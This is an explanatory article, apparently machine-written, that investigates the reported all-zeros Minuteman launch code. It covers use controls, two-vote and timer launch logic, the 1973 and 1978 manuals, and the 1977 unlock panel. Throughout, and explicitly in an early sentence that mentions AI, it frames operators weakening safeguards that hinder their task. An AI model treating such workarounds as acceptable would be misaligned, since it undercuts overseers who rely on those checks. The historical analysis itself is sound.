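# The reported all-zeros Minuteman launch code and how operators get around use controls

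## How Minuteman missiles were kept ready to launch and locked

The Minuteman is an American intercontinental ballistic missile that is kept in an underground silo and can carry a nuclear warhead about 13,000 kilometers. The US Air Force introduced it in 1962, kept 1,000 in the field from 1966 to 1985, and has 400 today, according to *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile*, a technical article that draws on published manuals. Until 1992 the missiles belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which also ran the country's nuclear bombers.

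A missile kept ready to launch needs use control, meaning any device or procedure that stops people from using it without authorization. One of Minuteman's use controls was a coded lock. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had left this lock set to eight zeros so that it could not delay a wartime launch, but the Air Force told Congress in 2014 that no one had ever used such a code. The conduct Blair described, in which people who run a system weaken a safeguard because it gets in the way of their task, also occurs in factories, hospitals and the use of AI.

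Suppose a fire inspector requires a restaurant's kitchen door to close itself. The waiters go through it two hundred times a night with both hands full, so they wedge it open. The restaurant is the operator, the person or organization that runs a system day to day and answers for its performance. The inspector is the overseer, the authority that imposes a safeguard on the operator and relies on it. Wedging the door is a workaround, a practice that leaves the safeguard formally in place but removes some or all of its effect.

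The president and the secretary of defense were the overseers of the missiles, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) was the operator. SAC was also an overseer of its own launch crews, since it wrote rules for them and relied on them to comply.

### Always and never

Presidents wanted nuclear weapons that would always work when properly ordered and never work otherwise, despite accidents, broken parts or malicious people. Sandia National Laboratories' documentary on weapons safety, *Always/Never*, is named after these two demands, and the political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict between them the always/never dilemma. According to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an article for the Air Force's 90th Missile Wing, missile officers call the ability to launch on the president's order "positive control" and the ability to prevent any other launch "nuclear surety".

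The "always" requirement meant that the missiles had to be ready at every hour of the year, including the hour after Soviet warheads had landed among them. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* sets out the usual reasoning that deterrence depends on an enemy's certainty that retaliation will follow even a surprise attack. Scott Sagan, who studied the accident record of the US nuclear forces, concluded in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that politicians had asked the military for the impossible. Milan reproduces the passage in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

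Keeping a missile locked conflicts with keeping it ready to launch, because each added lock is one more thing that can fail when a real order comes. If a launch depends on five steps that each work 99 times in 100, all five will work about 95 times in 100. Adding a sixth, equally reliable step lowers that to about 94. These figures are invented, and they are optimistic because in the war that SAC planned for, the enemy would have been attacking the headquarters that held the codes and the lines that carried them. A lock that needed a message from outside could have stayed shut when it had to open.

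Some measures help with both the "always" and the "never" demands. The Air Force screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons, and Wiese notes that the screening looks for people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn the key when they get one. A coded lock helps only with the "never" demand, and the protection it adds gives those responsible for the "always" demand reason to worry that it could prevent an ordered launch.

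### Ten missiles to a crew

Two officers run a flight of ten Minuteman missiles from a launch control center, an underground room at some distance from the silos. Nobody is stationed at the silos. Five flights make a squadron, which has 50 missiles and five launch control centers. A wing has 150 to 200 missiles and belongs to one air base.

In the University of Arkansas Press' *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description*, retired chief master sergeant Mitch Cannon describes the launch control center as it was around 1968. The floor hung from shock absorbers inside a sealed capsule, and the officers' chairs had harnesses, because the room and crew were meant to survive a nearby nuclear explosion and then launch the missiles. The commander faced ten columns of colored lights, one for each missile, and the deputy had a second console. After a modification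 in the late 1960s and early 1970s, each center could also check the state of the other 40 missiles in the squadron.

The two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with nuclear weapons or their controls, governed all work in this room. As Blair (2015) describes it, two qualified people had to watch each other whenever they came near a weapon or its control equipment. The rule also applied at the silos. After maintenance on a missile's guidance system, an officer and an airman, both armed, brought out the plug that carried part of the missile's launch code.

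The Air Force enforced parts of the rule with locks and seals. The launch keys and the papers for checking an order were kept in a small red box with two combination locks, one for each officer, and seals on the launch and enable switches would show whether anyone had touched them. Cannon supplied these details to *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016). Other parts of the rule depended only on the officers' obedience. In the early years, for example, both officers had to stay awake the whole time they were in the center.

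### From the order to the launch

Only the president can order a launch. The Pentagon's command center converts the decision into an emergency action message, a coded text of about 150 characters, according to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists. Under Strategic Air Command (SAC), the message could reach the crew by printer, by radio, or through a loudspeaker on leased telephone lines, which an automatic check tested every three seconds. The officers copied a voice message onto a form, then opened a sealed authenticator and compared the codes. The University of Arkansas Press account records a saying among crews that if the cook brought the message down with lunch and it authenticated, they would act on it.

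Two people do all of that checking with pieces of paper, and the missile plays no part in it. If the launch control center already contains every code the missile requires, a valid order gives the officers permission to launch but does not affect whether they can. SAC's historians called this physical ability to launch without any code from outside "independent launch capability."

Next the crew enables the missiles, a step that "prepares the missile for recognition of execute launch commands", according to the 1973 technical manual that Blair quotes. An officer in Wiese's article compares it to cocking a single-action pistol. Inside the missile, an electromechanical decoder keeps the first-stage motor's firing circuit physically open until the right code arrives, so that lightning or a stray current cannot ignite the motor. Crews tested this decoder daily with a code that moved it to just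 short of the armed position.

At the end of a countdown, both officers turn their keys in unison, and the switches are 12 feet apart, too far for one person to work both, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. On the present consoles, according to Wiese, a key and three other switches must turn at the same time.

The key turn sends a launch vote, the command a launch control center's crew uses to request a launch. The vote can go to any missile in the squadron, including those of other flights. A missile normally needs votes from two different centers, so four officers in two separate rooms have to act. Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* confirms the two-vote requirement for the current force. The second vote can also come from an airborne command post, but the crew in the aircraft can take control only if the crews on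 the ground allow it or the silo has lost contact with them.

Two is the smallest number of votes that stops a single crew from launching by itself. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of the five centers has an even chance of surviving an attack, independently of the rest. If all five had to vote, the squadron would be able to launch 3 times in 100. If two votes were required, it would be able to launch 81 times in 100, and if one were enough, 97 times. Requiring two votes instead of one therefore lowers the chance of being able to retaliate by 16 percentage points.

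The designers recovered most of that loss with a timer. According to the technical handbook behind *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile*, a missile starts the timer when it receives only one vote. If the time runs out and nothing else has happened, the missile launches. Any other center in the squadron can prevent this by sending an inhibit command first. A lone surviving crew could therefore still carry out its orders after a delay, but a rogue crew acting alone would succeed only if all four other crews failed to respond.

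An officer tells Wiese that "one crew can't launch by themselves". According to the handbook, that is true as long as someone else is there to object. The handbook describes an older version of the system, and the Air Force may have changed this since.

The commander's launch panel had a plastic cover to prevent accidental contact, but crews normally left it open because a safety requirement gave priority to instant access to the inhibit switch. Crews also tested the inhibit command every day with the real code, while the daily enable test used a substitute. But the designers let several other centers override a crew that tried to block a properly ordered launch, and Wiese's officers count this as part of positive control.

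Knight-Boyle points out that the missiles would still launch if six of a squadron's ten launch officers refused to act, provided that the remaining two crews voted to launch. Once the second vote arrived, gas generators would throw open the 80-ton silo doors. The crew's part would be over in less than five minutes, and the warheads, which nobody could recall, would land about half an hour later.

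### The president's card, the warhead's lock and the missile's code

At least three different things are called "the nuclear codes," and different people hold them, although popular accounts describe a single set that the president carries.

The president's identification code is printed on a plastic card, known as the biscuit, and comes from a code machine at the National Security Agency. The president reads from the card so that the command center can confirm who is speaking. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw his card out with his clothes and the FBI later recovered it from the trash, Knight-Boyle recounts. The lapse was serious, but the card could not have unlocked a missile. Even people close to the system blur the difference between identifying the president and unlocking a missile. Wiese writes that the National Security Agency and US Strategic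 Command provide the codes "needed to enable and launch" a Minuteman to the president as well as to the crews.

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into or attached to a nuclear weapon. Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher, thought Blair had confused PALs with the controls on missiles. In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), he wrote that a PAL sits inside the bomb's tamper-resistant barrier, while a separate system governs the vehicle that carries the bomb. The difference matters most if someone steals a warhead, because the PAL goes with the warhead and the missile's lock stays behind. A PAL's code can be held at any level of command, from a distant headquarters down to the officer who guards the weapon.

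The launch-enable code makes a Minuteman missile ready to accept a launch command but does nothing to the warhead. Until 1977, the crew had this code in the launch control center. SAC then removed it, and crews had to wait for an unlock code in the launch order. Blair takes both facts from SAC's official history for 1977.

Bellovin's distinction is sound engineering, but officials did not always observe it. The US government's definition of a PAL covers devices that prevent launching as well as arming, and in 1963 the Defense Department was discussing a "permissive link" for Minuteman. People who call the Minuteman lock a PAL are using the term loosely, as officials also did. This causes confusion when people assume that an order about PALs in warheads also applied to Minuteman.

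### What Kennedy ordered in June 1962

The order usually cited is *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO", which President John F. Kennedy issued on June 6, 1962. Kennedy committed the government to buy suitable devices for "all nuclear weapons now dispersed and to be dispersed to NATO commands", whether American or allied forces held them. He asked the secretary of defense for an installation schedule and the Atomic Energy Commission for urgent research on more advanced devices.

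The problem in Europe was custody, because American bombs hung under allied aircraft with very little to prevent their misuse. Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, relates that in late 1960 a senior member of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory advised an American soldier in West Germany to shoot at the bombs on German fighter-bombers if he ever feared their misuse, which in effect made the soldier's gun the use control.

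Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out five options in an attached memorandum of May 29. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the widest, which also covered American weapons in Britain and those for naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. Wiesner estimated that it would cost about $23 million and expected the work to be finished by August 1964.

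Neither Kennedy nor Wiesner mentioned Minuteman. They named the Jupiter, shorter-range arms such as the Honest John and the Nike Hercules, an artillery shell, and the small Davy Crockett, for which Wiesner had no lock to offer. All were for the European theater, whereas Minuteman silos were in the American interior. Later papers fit the reading that Kennedy's order did not cover Minuteman. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963), from March, concerns only the NATO program. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August, 14 months after Kennedy's order, officials were still putting off a decision on Minuteman until they had a feasibility report. If SAC did neutralize a lock on Minuteman, it was not defying Memorandum 160. Some other instruction may have required the lock, but that would need separate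 evidence.

Bellovin goes further and says that PALs had nothing to do with America's own launch officers, because the threat was physical capture. He is right about the Minuteman crews, but the purpose of PALs was broader than guarding against capture. Wiesner listed control over unauthorized use by "our own or allied military forces" in a crisis or in battle among the aims a lock might serve, and he expected the available equipment to deter such use.

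Wiesner also addressed the always/never problem. He reported general agreement that the new locks would not make the weapons themselves less reliable. The weapons would be useless, however, if the number failed to arrive from higher headquarters, which he called a problem of communication and management. He told Kennedy that, if circumstances demanded it, the government could release the number to the American officer with the unit in the field. This would return the weapon to the level of readiness and control it had before the lock was installed.

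## Bruce Blair's claim, the Air Force's denial and the technical manuals

Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, believed he had put locks on Minuteman, whether or not Memorandum 160 covered the missile. When Bruce Blair asked him about the locks in January 2004, McNamara said he had personally seen to their installation and had thought them essential to central control of the missiles. Blair told him that the locks had been installed but that everyone knew the combination. "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged," McNamara said. "Who the hell authorized that?"

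Blair (2004) made the conversation public a month later in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, a column for the Center for Defense Information, the research group he headed. He wrote that SAC's headquarters in Omaha had quietly set the locks to all zeros to get around them, and that they were still set that way when he was a launch officer in the early to mid-1970s. Under their launch checklist, he and his crewmate had to check that nobody had accidentally dialed any digit except zero into the locking panel. In Blair's view, SAC worried much less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock holding up a wartime order. He wrote that the Air Force activated the locks in 1977.

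Blair had read the checklist and sat in front of the panel, so he could know some of this first-hand. But he could only have learned from other people what SAC's headquarters had decided years earlier and why, and he named no sources.

Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, according to the National Park Service's *Bruce Blair*. In Montana, his crew was responsible for ten Minuteman II missiles and was the backup for 40 more. He later supported SAC's airborne command post from a base in Nebraska. He was on duty underground in October 1973 when the Nixon administration raised the alert level during the Arab-Israeli war, and he and his crewmate took the keys and authentication codes out of the safe and strapped themselves into their chairs. In a 2015 interview, he said a crew could launch within 60 seconds of receiving an order. He listed the steps as decoding the order, fetching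 the keys and codes, and arming, targeting and firing the missiles, and did not mention dialing in a number from the message.

Blair had begun complaining about the missing lock long before 2004. After leaving the service, he asked the Air Force, first by letter and then through members of Congress, to consider what terrorists could do if they got into a launch control center. In 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article, "The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs". Damn Interesting's *I've Got the Same Combination on My Luggage* (2005) reprints passages that appear to come from it. According to these passages, crew members can technically launch as many as 50 missiles, with or without approval from above, unless a PAL "or its equivalent" prevents it. The passages also describe thousands of visitors a year touring on-duty launch control centers without any clearance.

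A reader of the blog Making Light looked up the 1977 article and found only complaints that too many people had access to the Minuteman codes and that nobody was using PALs, with nothing about zeros. Blair's central point, that a crew could launch without any code from outside, was therefore in print three years after he left the Air Force, when his memory was fresh and the Air Force could easily have corrected him. The claim about the zeros, which made the story famous, appeared 27 years later.

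### The question from Congress and the reply

Military.com covered the column that June in a short item, *Launch Codes for Dummies* (2004), and computer security specialists discussed it on a cryptography mailing list. It reached a mass audience only in late 2013, through Today I Found Out's *For Nearly Two Decades the Nuclear Launch Code at all Minuteman Silos*. The technology site Gizmodo carried a version, and the University of Chicago's *For 20 Years the Nuclear Launch Code at US Minuteman Silos* (2013) preserves part of it.

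The House Armed Services Committee then asked the Pentagon whether the Air Force had used a launch code of eight zeros from 1962 to 1977. The military answered that such a code "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile), according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*. Foreign Policy had obtained the answer in January 2014. Blair (2015), in his written reply to the Air Force, quotes the same sentence with "or launch" after "enable". The difference matters little because his claim was about the enabling step, and both versions deny it.

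According to Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020), the Air Force also told Congress in its reply that a launch takes two "separate and distinct processes". Crews must first unlock ("enable") the missile, and then two launch control centers must command it to launch, using a series of codes that the centers do not store.

All of that fairly describes the system after 1977, but the committee had asked about the years before. Blair objects that the Air Force said an outside code was needed throughout the 1970s and left out the 1977 change of equipment. The Air Force also illustrated its answer with a photograph of a launch enable panel whose wheels were set to P7P7P7P7P7P7, the normal setting in a March 1978 manual. If Blair describes the document correctly, the photograph showed the panel that replaced the one the committee had asked about.

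### The manuals of 1973 and 1978

Blair's reply also cited documents that other people could look up, which his column had not done. The oldest one relevant to the zeros is an unclassified set of operating instructions for the Minuteman weapon system, first issued in June 1969. Blair quotes the version amended on June 13, 1973, when he was serving.

Crews used two panels in the launch control center to enable the missiles. The launch enable panel had eight thumbwheels, small numbered wheels like those on a briefcase lock, and a triangular switch that normally pointed straight up. It fed a code to the program control panel, from which the crew sent the enable command to the missiles. According to the manual, the eight wheels stood at 00000000 "under normal conditions". To enable the missiles, a crew member first turned the triangular switch 45 degrees to the right. The "secure code for enable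 command is made available" to the program control panel at that point, according to the manual.

Turning the switch was step 5 in the launch checklist. Blair reports that the checklist had no earlier step for dialing anything into the wheels and no mention of an unlock code.

The sentence describes the panel only "under normal conditions," so on its own it would also fit a panel that stayed at zero until a real number arrived in a nuclear war. Blair says that he and thousands of other former crew members can confirm that the wheels stayed at zero during the firing sequence too. The missing checklist step is better evidence than this testimony. Although an omission usually proves little, crews launched by following the checklist line by line, so if the lock had required a new number, the checklist would have included a step for dialing it.

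By March 1978 the checklist had such a line:

| | Manual as amended June 1973 | Manual as amended March 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal setting of the wheels | 00000000 | P7P7P7P7P7P7 |
| What the crew does with the wheels before turning the enable switch | Nothing | Inserts the unlock code (step 16A) |
| Where the number comes from | No number needed | The launch order |

The label 16A suggests that an editor added the step to an existing list. Blair says that no earlier manual in the series, which goes back to 1962, mentions unlock codes.

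The change of panel also answers an objection from Michael Maggelet, who worked on PALs for the US Air Force in Europe during the Cold War. Maggelet (2019), in *US Nuclear Weapons Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert*, ridicules the idea of eight zeros, saying the Minuteman panel "contains only six code wheels". His count fits the 1978 manual, since six wheels, each showing a letter and a number, would give its P7P7P7P7P7P7. But the panel in the 1973 manual, which Blair reproduces a picture of, had eight wheels.

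Blair does not mention that the manuals he compares are for different missiles. The 1973 manual's designation, LGM30F, belongs to the Minuteman II, and the 1978 manual's, LGM30G, belongs to the Minuteman III. The two panels could in principle have differed because the missiles did, rather than because the Air Force changed anything between 1973 and 1978.

SAC's official history for 1977, completed in August 1978, rules this out. It describes a program to let one officer in a launch control center (LCC) sleep while the other stayed awake. To allow this, SAC had to end the center's independent launch capability. It did so "by removing the launch enable code from the LCC" and installing a remodeled panel that could enable a missile only with an unlock code from the launch order.

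This passage is the strongest evidence, because SAC's historians had no reason to make their own command look lax. It confirms that until the modification, a launch control center held everything it needed to enable its missiles, but it does not mention zeros. No manual that Blair quotes gives the wheel setting for the Minuteman III before 1977, so the documents establish the zeros only for the Minuteman II.

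### What the zeros did

The documents show that the wheels were at zero and that nobody had to move them. Whether the Air Force's denial is true depends on what the wheels did, which the documents do not show.

Blair believes that 00000000 was the combination. He says that the crews knew the number and knew that the missiles would not accept a launch command without it. The check in the launch checklist supports him, because crews would have no reason to confirm that the wheels read zero unless another reading would cause trouble. The wheels' name, "code insert", also suggests that the digits on them were a code or part of one.

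The wording of the 1973 manual suggests instead that zero was a neutral setting and the real code was stored behind the panel. "Secure code" would be an odd name for eight zeros printed in an unclassified book. It fits better if the equipment held a secret number and the switch released it to the next panel. SAC's historians also wrote of "removing" the enable code from the center, which makes sense for something stored in a machine or a safe, whereas a combination that every officer knew by heart could only have been changed.

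The two views may be compatible, as an invented design shows. No published document describes the actual circuit. Suppose that the electronics store the number 4152, that the missile requires 4152, and that the panel adds the number on the wheels to the stored number. The missile can then be enabled only with the wheels at 0000. To lock the crew out, an engineer changes the stored number to 1111, and headquarters keeps 3041 to send with a launch order. In such a system, a launch officer who said that the missiles would not enable unless the wheels read zero and an engineer who said that the enable code was never zero could both be telling the truth.

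An anonymous commenter on Damn Interesting similarly says that the wheels were kept at zero so that SAC could change the code in an emergency if the stored one was compromised. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would explain why a panel had wheels that no checklist required anyone to turn.

A third possibility is that the wheel settings had no effect on the missiles. A man who describes himself as a former Minuteman crew commander, later an analyst at SAC headquarters, writes on the same page that a memory cell containing eight zeros does not prove that the missile's software used it. He says the missiles could not respond to a code from outside until about 1977, when the contractors Boeing and Sylvania modified the equipment in the centers and the software in the missiles. If so, the check for zeros was only a routine step.

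In *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, *Command and Control*, Blair (2014) wrote that before 1977 crews needed no unlock codes to launch. That description fits any of these designs. A year after the review, answering the Air Force, he insisted that the code was eight zeros. The earlier statement is safer, and SAC's history supports it directly.

The Air Force told Congress something false if 00000000 was the combination. If the equipment stored a different number, the Air Force's sentence about eight zeros is literally true, and Blair was wrong to call the zeros a "secret unlock code". The evidence somewhat favors a different number, because of the phrase "secure code" and the historians' word "removing", but it doesn't settle the question.

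Whether the officers supplied eight zeros that everyone knew or turned a switch that released a number they never saw, they could enable their missiles without anything from the president, SAC headquarters in Omaha or anyone else. Even a literally true denial would have misled the committee, which was trying to find out whether the missiles had a working lock. The Air Force also stated that the centers do not store the codes. If it meant this to cover the years before 1977, SAC's own historians had contradicted it in 1978.

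HuffPost pointed out in 2013 that a crew that had enabled its missiles still had to launch them, which involved two keys, a locked safe and codes for authenticating an order. The keys and the second launch vote were physical obstacles, but the authentication codes could not stop officers who did not care whether an order was genuine. Two crews acting together could therefore have launched. A single crew would have had to wait for the timer that starts after one vote, which Blair says runs for at least 30 minutes, and could have launched only if no other crew in the squadron sent a veto. A working code lock would have added an obstacle that four disloyal officers, or four hostages, could not have overcome from inside the two rooms.

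### Other witnesses

In 2013, a reader of Making Light objected that "there is only one voice saying this about the bomb codes" and proposed treating the story as unproven until another former launch officer confirmed it. That was reasonable at the time and is still partly right.

Schlosser came closest to meeting the demand. In a January 2014 article for the New Yorker, which Common Dreams (2014) republished, he noted the Air Force's denial but wrote that "more than one source" had told him the code was 00000000 at every Minuteman site. He did not name the sources there, and readers cannot tell whether they had served on launch crews or seen the panel. The sentence spread well beyond the article. Candler Blog's *The Truths Behind ‘Dr. Strangelove’* (2014), for example, quoted it within days.

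People who claim to have served also commented on Damn Interesting, and they disagree with each other. The former crew commander supports Blair on the substance, since he too says outside codes arrived in about 1977. Like SAC's historians, he says they were introduced to save manpower, which let one officer sleep. But he rejects the idea that the zeros were a code. Other commenters say zero was only a convenient starting point from which a crew could dial the real number faster. According to the documents, however, the panel on which crews dialed a number was the one installed in 1977, and its starting point was not zero. One of these commenters also says all ten launch control centers had to vote before anything could launch, but a squadron has five centers and two votes are enough. Anonymous comments are weak evidence either way, though the former commander's deserves more weight than the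 rest because its details match documents.

Steven Bellovin criticized Blair for confusing PALs with controls on the missile, but he did not dispute that the launch code was all zeros. He wrote that he was "not particularly surprised" by the zeros, given how much the Pentagon feared that a lock or a procedure would fail in wartime. Blair's confusion puzzled him because he respected Blair's work and cited one of his books.

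He later asked Blair about it by email and described the answer in a comment on Making Light. Blair granted that the distinction was technically correct, but said that in the silos the same coded switch armed both the missile and the warhead. Blair had blurred the difference on purpose, because it was subtle and the public did not know it. The simplification misled writers who read that the locks were PALs. They looked for the order that had created PALs, found Kennedy's memorandum of June 1962, and concluded that SAC had defied the president. Bellovin called that part of the newer articles "just wrong".

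Popular versions of the story also cite an expert in Blair's support. Offgrid's *Nuclear Knowledge* says that "testimony from other nuclear security experts" backs him, and quotes an unnamed expert who calls Blair correct about "the major historical narrative at stake". Commonplace Facts identifies the expert as Jeffrey Lewis, then director of the East Asia Nonproliferation Program at the Monterey Institute, who made the remark after reviewing information that Blair had given him.

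The rest of Lewis's sentence shows that he meant the narrative that the Air Force, and SAC above all, generally resisted technical safeguards for fear that they would make the weapons harder to use in a war. His judgment is useful on SAC's general attitude but adds nothing on the all-zeros code, which he was not vouching for. He was a single expert working from Blair's own material, not a witness.

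Some critics have attacked Blair's reliability. According to Warrior Maven, a military affairs site, he once claimed that as a launch officer he alone could have launched America's missiles, then retracted the claim after sustained criticism. Even if that is accurate, it concerns a different claim. By 2015 the case for a launch capability that needed no outside codes no longer depended on Blair's word, because he had cited the Air Force's own documents by title, date and paragraph number.

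### When the zeros began

The House committee asked about the years 1962 to 1977. Offgrid and Today I Found Out say the all-zeros code lasted nearly 20 years. Damn Interesting says 17, which would put the start in 1960, two years before the first Minuteman went on alert. Blair encouraged such figures when he wrote in 2004 that the code had stayed the same "during the height of the nuclear crises of the Cold War", although he had seen the panel only in the 1970s.

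The first missiles had no number wheels. According to the retired maintenance chief who described the launch control center for the University of Arkansas Press, the crew enabled a Minuteman I from a panel on the deputy's side, which had ten toggle switches, one for each missile in the flight. The panel sent a steady tone down a cable to every silo, and the missile stayed safe as long as the tone arrived. When the deputy threw a switch, the tone stopped and that missile was armed. Crews tested this whenever a maintenance team was about to leave a silo. The deputy interrupted the tone, and the team watched an indicator move from S, for safe, to A, for armed, and back when the tone returned.

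This panel had no combination to set to zero. The deputy could arm the missiles by flipping ten switches. The National Park Service's description of a launch, in which the deputy flips a row of "arming" switches, one for each missile, fits the toggle panel better than the wheels.

The toggle panel stopped serving its original purpose with the Force Modification, a refit of the launch control centers in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The Air Force reused the old hardware for reporting faults in the silos and installed new enabling equipment above it. The eight wheels most likely arrived with this refit or soon after. The 1973 manual describes their normal setting in paragraph 3-33A, and that numbering suggests the passage was added after the manual was first issued in 1969. The former crew commander on Damn Interesting recalls that the modernized centers had no rack space for equipment to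 send an eight-digit command until 1970, and that they first used it for a different purpose, to send a command to cancel a launch.

Schlosser dates the arrival of coded switches on American missiles to the early 1970s in the article that Common Dreams republished, but to the late 1970s in a passage of his book that Blair quotes. Both dates can be right if the wheels came first and the outside code followed in 1977.

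On this evidence, the zeros were in use for about seven years, perhaps a little longer at some bases. For about 15 years, from the first alert in October 1962 until the new panels were installed, crews could enable their missiles without an outside code. The popular story mistakenly uses the 15-year figure for the zeros.

The Gizmodo version, as the University of Chicago preserves it, wrongly applies the code to "all 50" of the missiles. Fifty missiles made up one squadron, and SAC had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It also has the number written on the checklist in case anyone forgot it, but the checklist line Blair described was there to make sure nobody had moved the wheels, not to tell the crew a combination. Offgrid adds that someone who got past the zeros would have controlled the missile but not an armed warhead, which would have needed keys, sealed envelopes and codes checked over a secure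 telephone. Those were steps in launching the missile, not a separate lock on the warhead.

Accounts of the later system also contain mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Peace Through Deterrence’ in Underground Bunkers*, written while SAC still existed, says crews dial a 16-digit code that only the president or his successors possess. Blair told the National Park Service that the president has no such code and that the military holds the unlock codes for the missiles. The article does confirm that by then crews needed a code from outside the room.

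### Who decided

No published document records a decision to set the wheels to zero. The only direct source is Blair's 2004 statement that SAC "quietly decided" to circumvent the locks. Blair cited no source for this in his 2015 reply, though he gave references for everything else. He was a junior officer who arrived in 1972, probably after the setting had been chosen.

There is even less evidence for Offgrid's account, in which McNamara personally supervised the installation of the locks in the silos and SAC reset them shortly after he and his staff left. Blair did not write that. McNamara left office in February 1968, around the time the refit was getting under way, and if the wheels were introduced in about 1970, he could not have supervised their installation. Blair himself told Bellovin, in emails that Bellovin summarized on Making Light, that use control on Minuteman began in about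 1976 or 1977, which is hard to reconcile with a lock that McNamara had put in place in the 1960s.

McNamara may have been thinking of the PALs in Europe, or of equipment he had approved that arrived after he left office. He was 87 when Blair spoke to him, and Blair's column is the only record of the conversation. According to the one contemporary paper on the point, from August 1963, the Defense Department was still waiting for a study of whether a lock on Minuteman was feasible. McNamara's outrage is good evidence that he thought the missiles had a working lock, but it does little to show that he had ordered one.

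The published manual is evidence against a plot, since people who want to hide something from the secretary of defense do not usually print it in an unclassified book and distribute it to every launch crew. SAC could still have left its superiors uninformed without hiding anything, because few civilians in the Pentagon would have read paragraph 3-33A of the operating instructions, and fewer would have understood what it implied.

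A lock set to zero does not always mean that someone has acted without a superior's knowledge. Blair describes how SAC handled the bombs for its alert bombers. The bombs' PALs were active while they were in storage on the base. When crews loaded the bombs onto the aircraft, they "zeroed out" the PALs and relied on a coded switch in the cockpit that controlled the bomb bay. Zeroing was the ordinary way to turn off the PALs once the cockpit switch had taken over. Before 1977, the Minuteman panel had no second code lock to take over, so control relied on the two-person rule and the need for two votes, both of which depended on the crews.

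A more mundane explanation for the zeros is that the lock had never been switched on. The former crew commander on Damn Interesting says that contractors such as Boeing routinely built in features that the Air Force wanted but could not yet afford, so that it could buy them in a later budget. Eight wheels that did nothing until 1977 would fit that pattern. Blair's wording would also fit, since he wrote that he had urged the Air Force to activate the locks and that it did so in 1977.

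If that is what happened, SAC left a safeguard unused for several years rather than disabling it, and the secretaries who followed McNamara did not ask about it, though he had believed in it. Calling the zeros a workaround in the full sense would take evidence that someone above SAC had required a working code lock on Minuteman before 1977 and believed it was in operation. The only evidence of that belief is McNamara's recollection, and nobody has published such a requirement.

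## Sleeping launch crews and the new unlock panel of 1977

The panel that ended the crews' independent launch capability in 1977 resulted from a plan to employ fewer launch officers. SAC could do this only if one officer slept while the other kept watch, which the two-person rule prevented.

The Air Force had not always read the rule so strictly. In the first years of Minuteman, a crew spent 24 hours in the launch control center six to eight times a month, and one of the two officers could lie down on a bunk there. People called this "rest" and avoided the word "sleep", according to the Association of Air Force Missileers' *The Minuteman Missile Combat Crew Member*. In the summer of 1965 the Air Force, citing nuclear safety, announced that officers could no longer rest underground in some versions of the system, including the new one at Grand Forks, North Dakota.

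Keeping both officers awake was expensive. SAC first added a third officer to each crew, so that one could sleep in a bedroom at ground level while the other two sat at the consoles. A couple of years later it went back to crews of two but sent two crews to each site, where they took turns underground over 36 to 48 hours. At Grand Forks the usual tour lasted 40 hours, 24 of them in the launch control center. One of the two crews finished at two or three in the morning and drove back to base across North Dakota.

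Craig Manson, a former launch officer quoted in the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*, called the 40-hour tours "really draining physiologically". He spent eight hours downstairs, where he was "not supposed to sleep", then eight hours upstairs, then went down again. Two Air Force captains, Anderson and Barnett (1981), wrote in *An Analysis of the Effects of the Rivet Save Modification* that alert duty was normally "very boring" and that crews got shielded televisions and radios only in the mid-1970s.

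Blair wrote in 2015 that crews "had been sleeping on the job all along" and that the Air Force "turned a blind eye" to this and to countless other "field procedures" that weakened nuclear security. He did not name any commander who knew, and "all along" is too sweeping because officers who lay down before 1965 had permission. But the ban was in force when Blair served, and he was describing his own workplace. If he is right, commanders tolerated a workaround in which often only one officer kept watch, although the rule still required two.

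### Six hundred fewer officers

On September 6, 1974, Air Force headquarters authorized the "Rivet Save Minuteman Manning Modification Program", according to Strategic Air Command's *SAC Missile Chronology 1939-1988*. It was meant to cut the authorized Minuteman crew force by about 600. SAC would shorten the tour from 36 hours to 24 and let one officer sleep in the launch control center. New circuits would remove "the remote possibility of an unauthorized launch by a single crew member".

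The savings came from the schedule. Under the old one, as Anderson and Barnett describe it, a crew served five 36-hour tours a month and spent 24 hours of each underground, for a total of 120 hours. Under the new one, it served up to eight 24-hour alerts, all underground, for as many as 192 hours. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so the minimum number of crews per center fell from six to four. SAC kept more than the minimum because officers also train, take leave and fall ill, but the drop from six to four matches the one-third cut that the two captains report.

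SAC's staffing figures match too. A history of its alert forces (Strategic Air Command, 1991) lists 1,185 authorized missile crews at the end of 1976, 985 at the end of 1977 and 885 at the end of 1978. The drop of 300 crews, at two officers each, accounts for the 600 people. The totals include crews for the larger Titan II missile, which Rivet Save did not cover. If 300 crews were a third of the Minuteman force, SAC had started with about 900. The chronology gives no dollar figure for the savings, but a former launch officer at Minot, writing on the blog Rainbow Arc of Fire (2012), also remembers that the Air Force "decided to save money". He writes that it let officers who wanted to leave the service do so early and allowed one member of each remaining crew to sleep.

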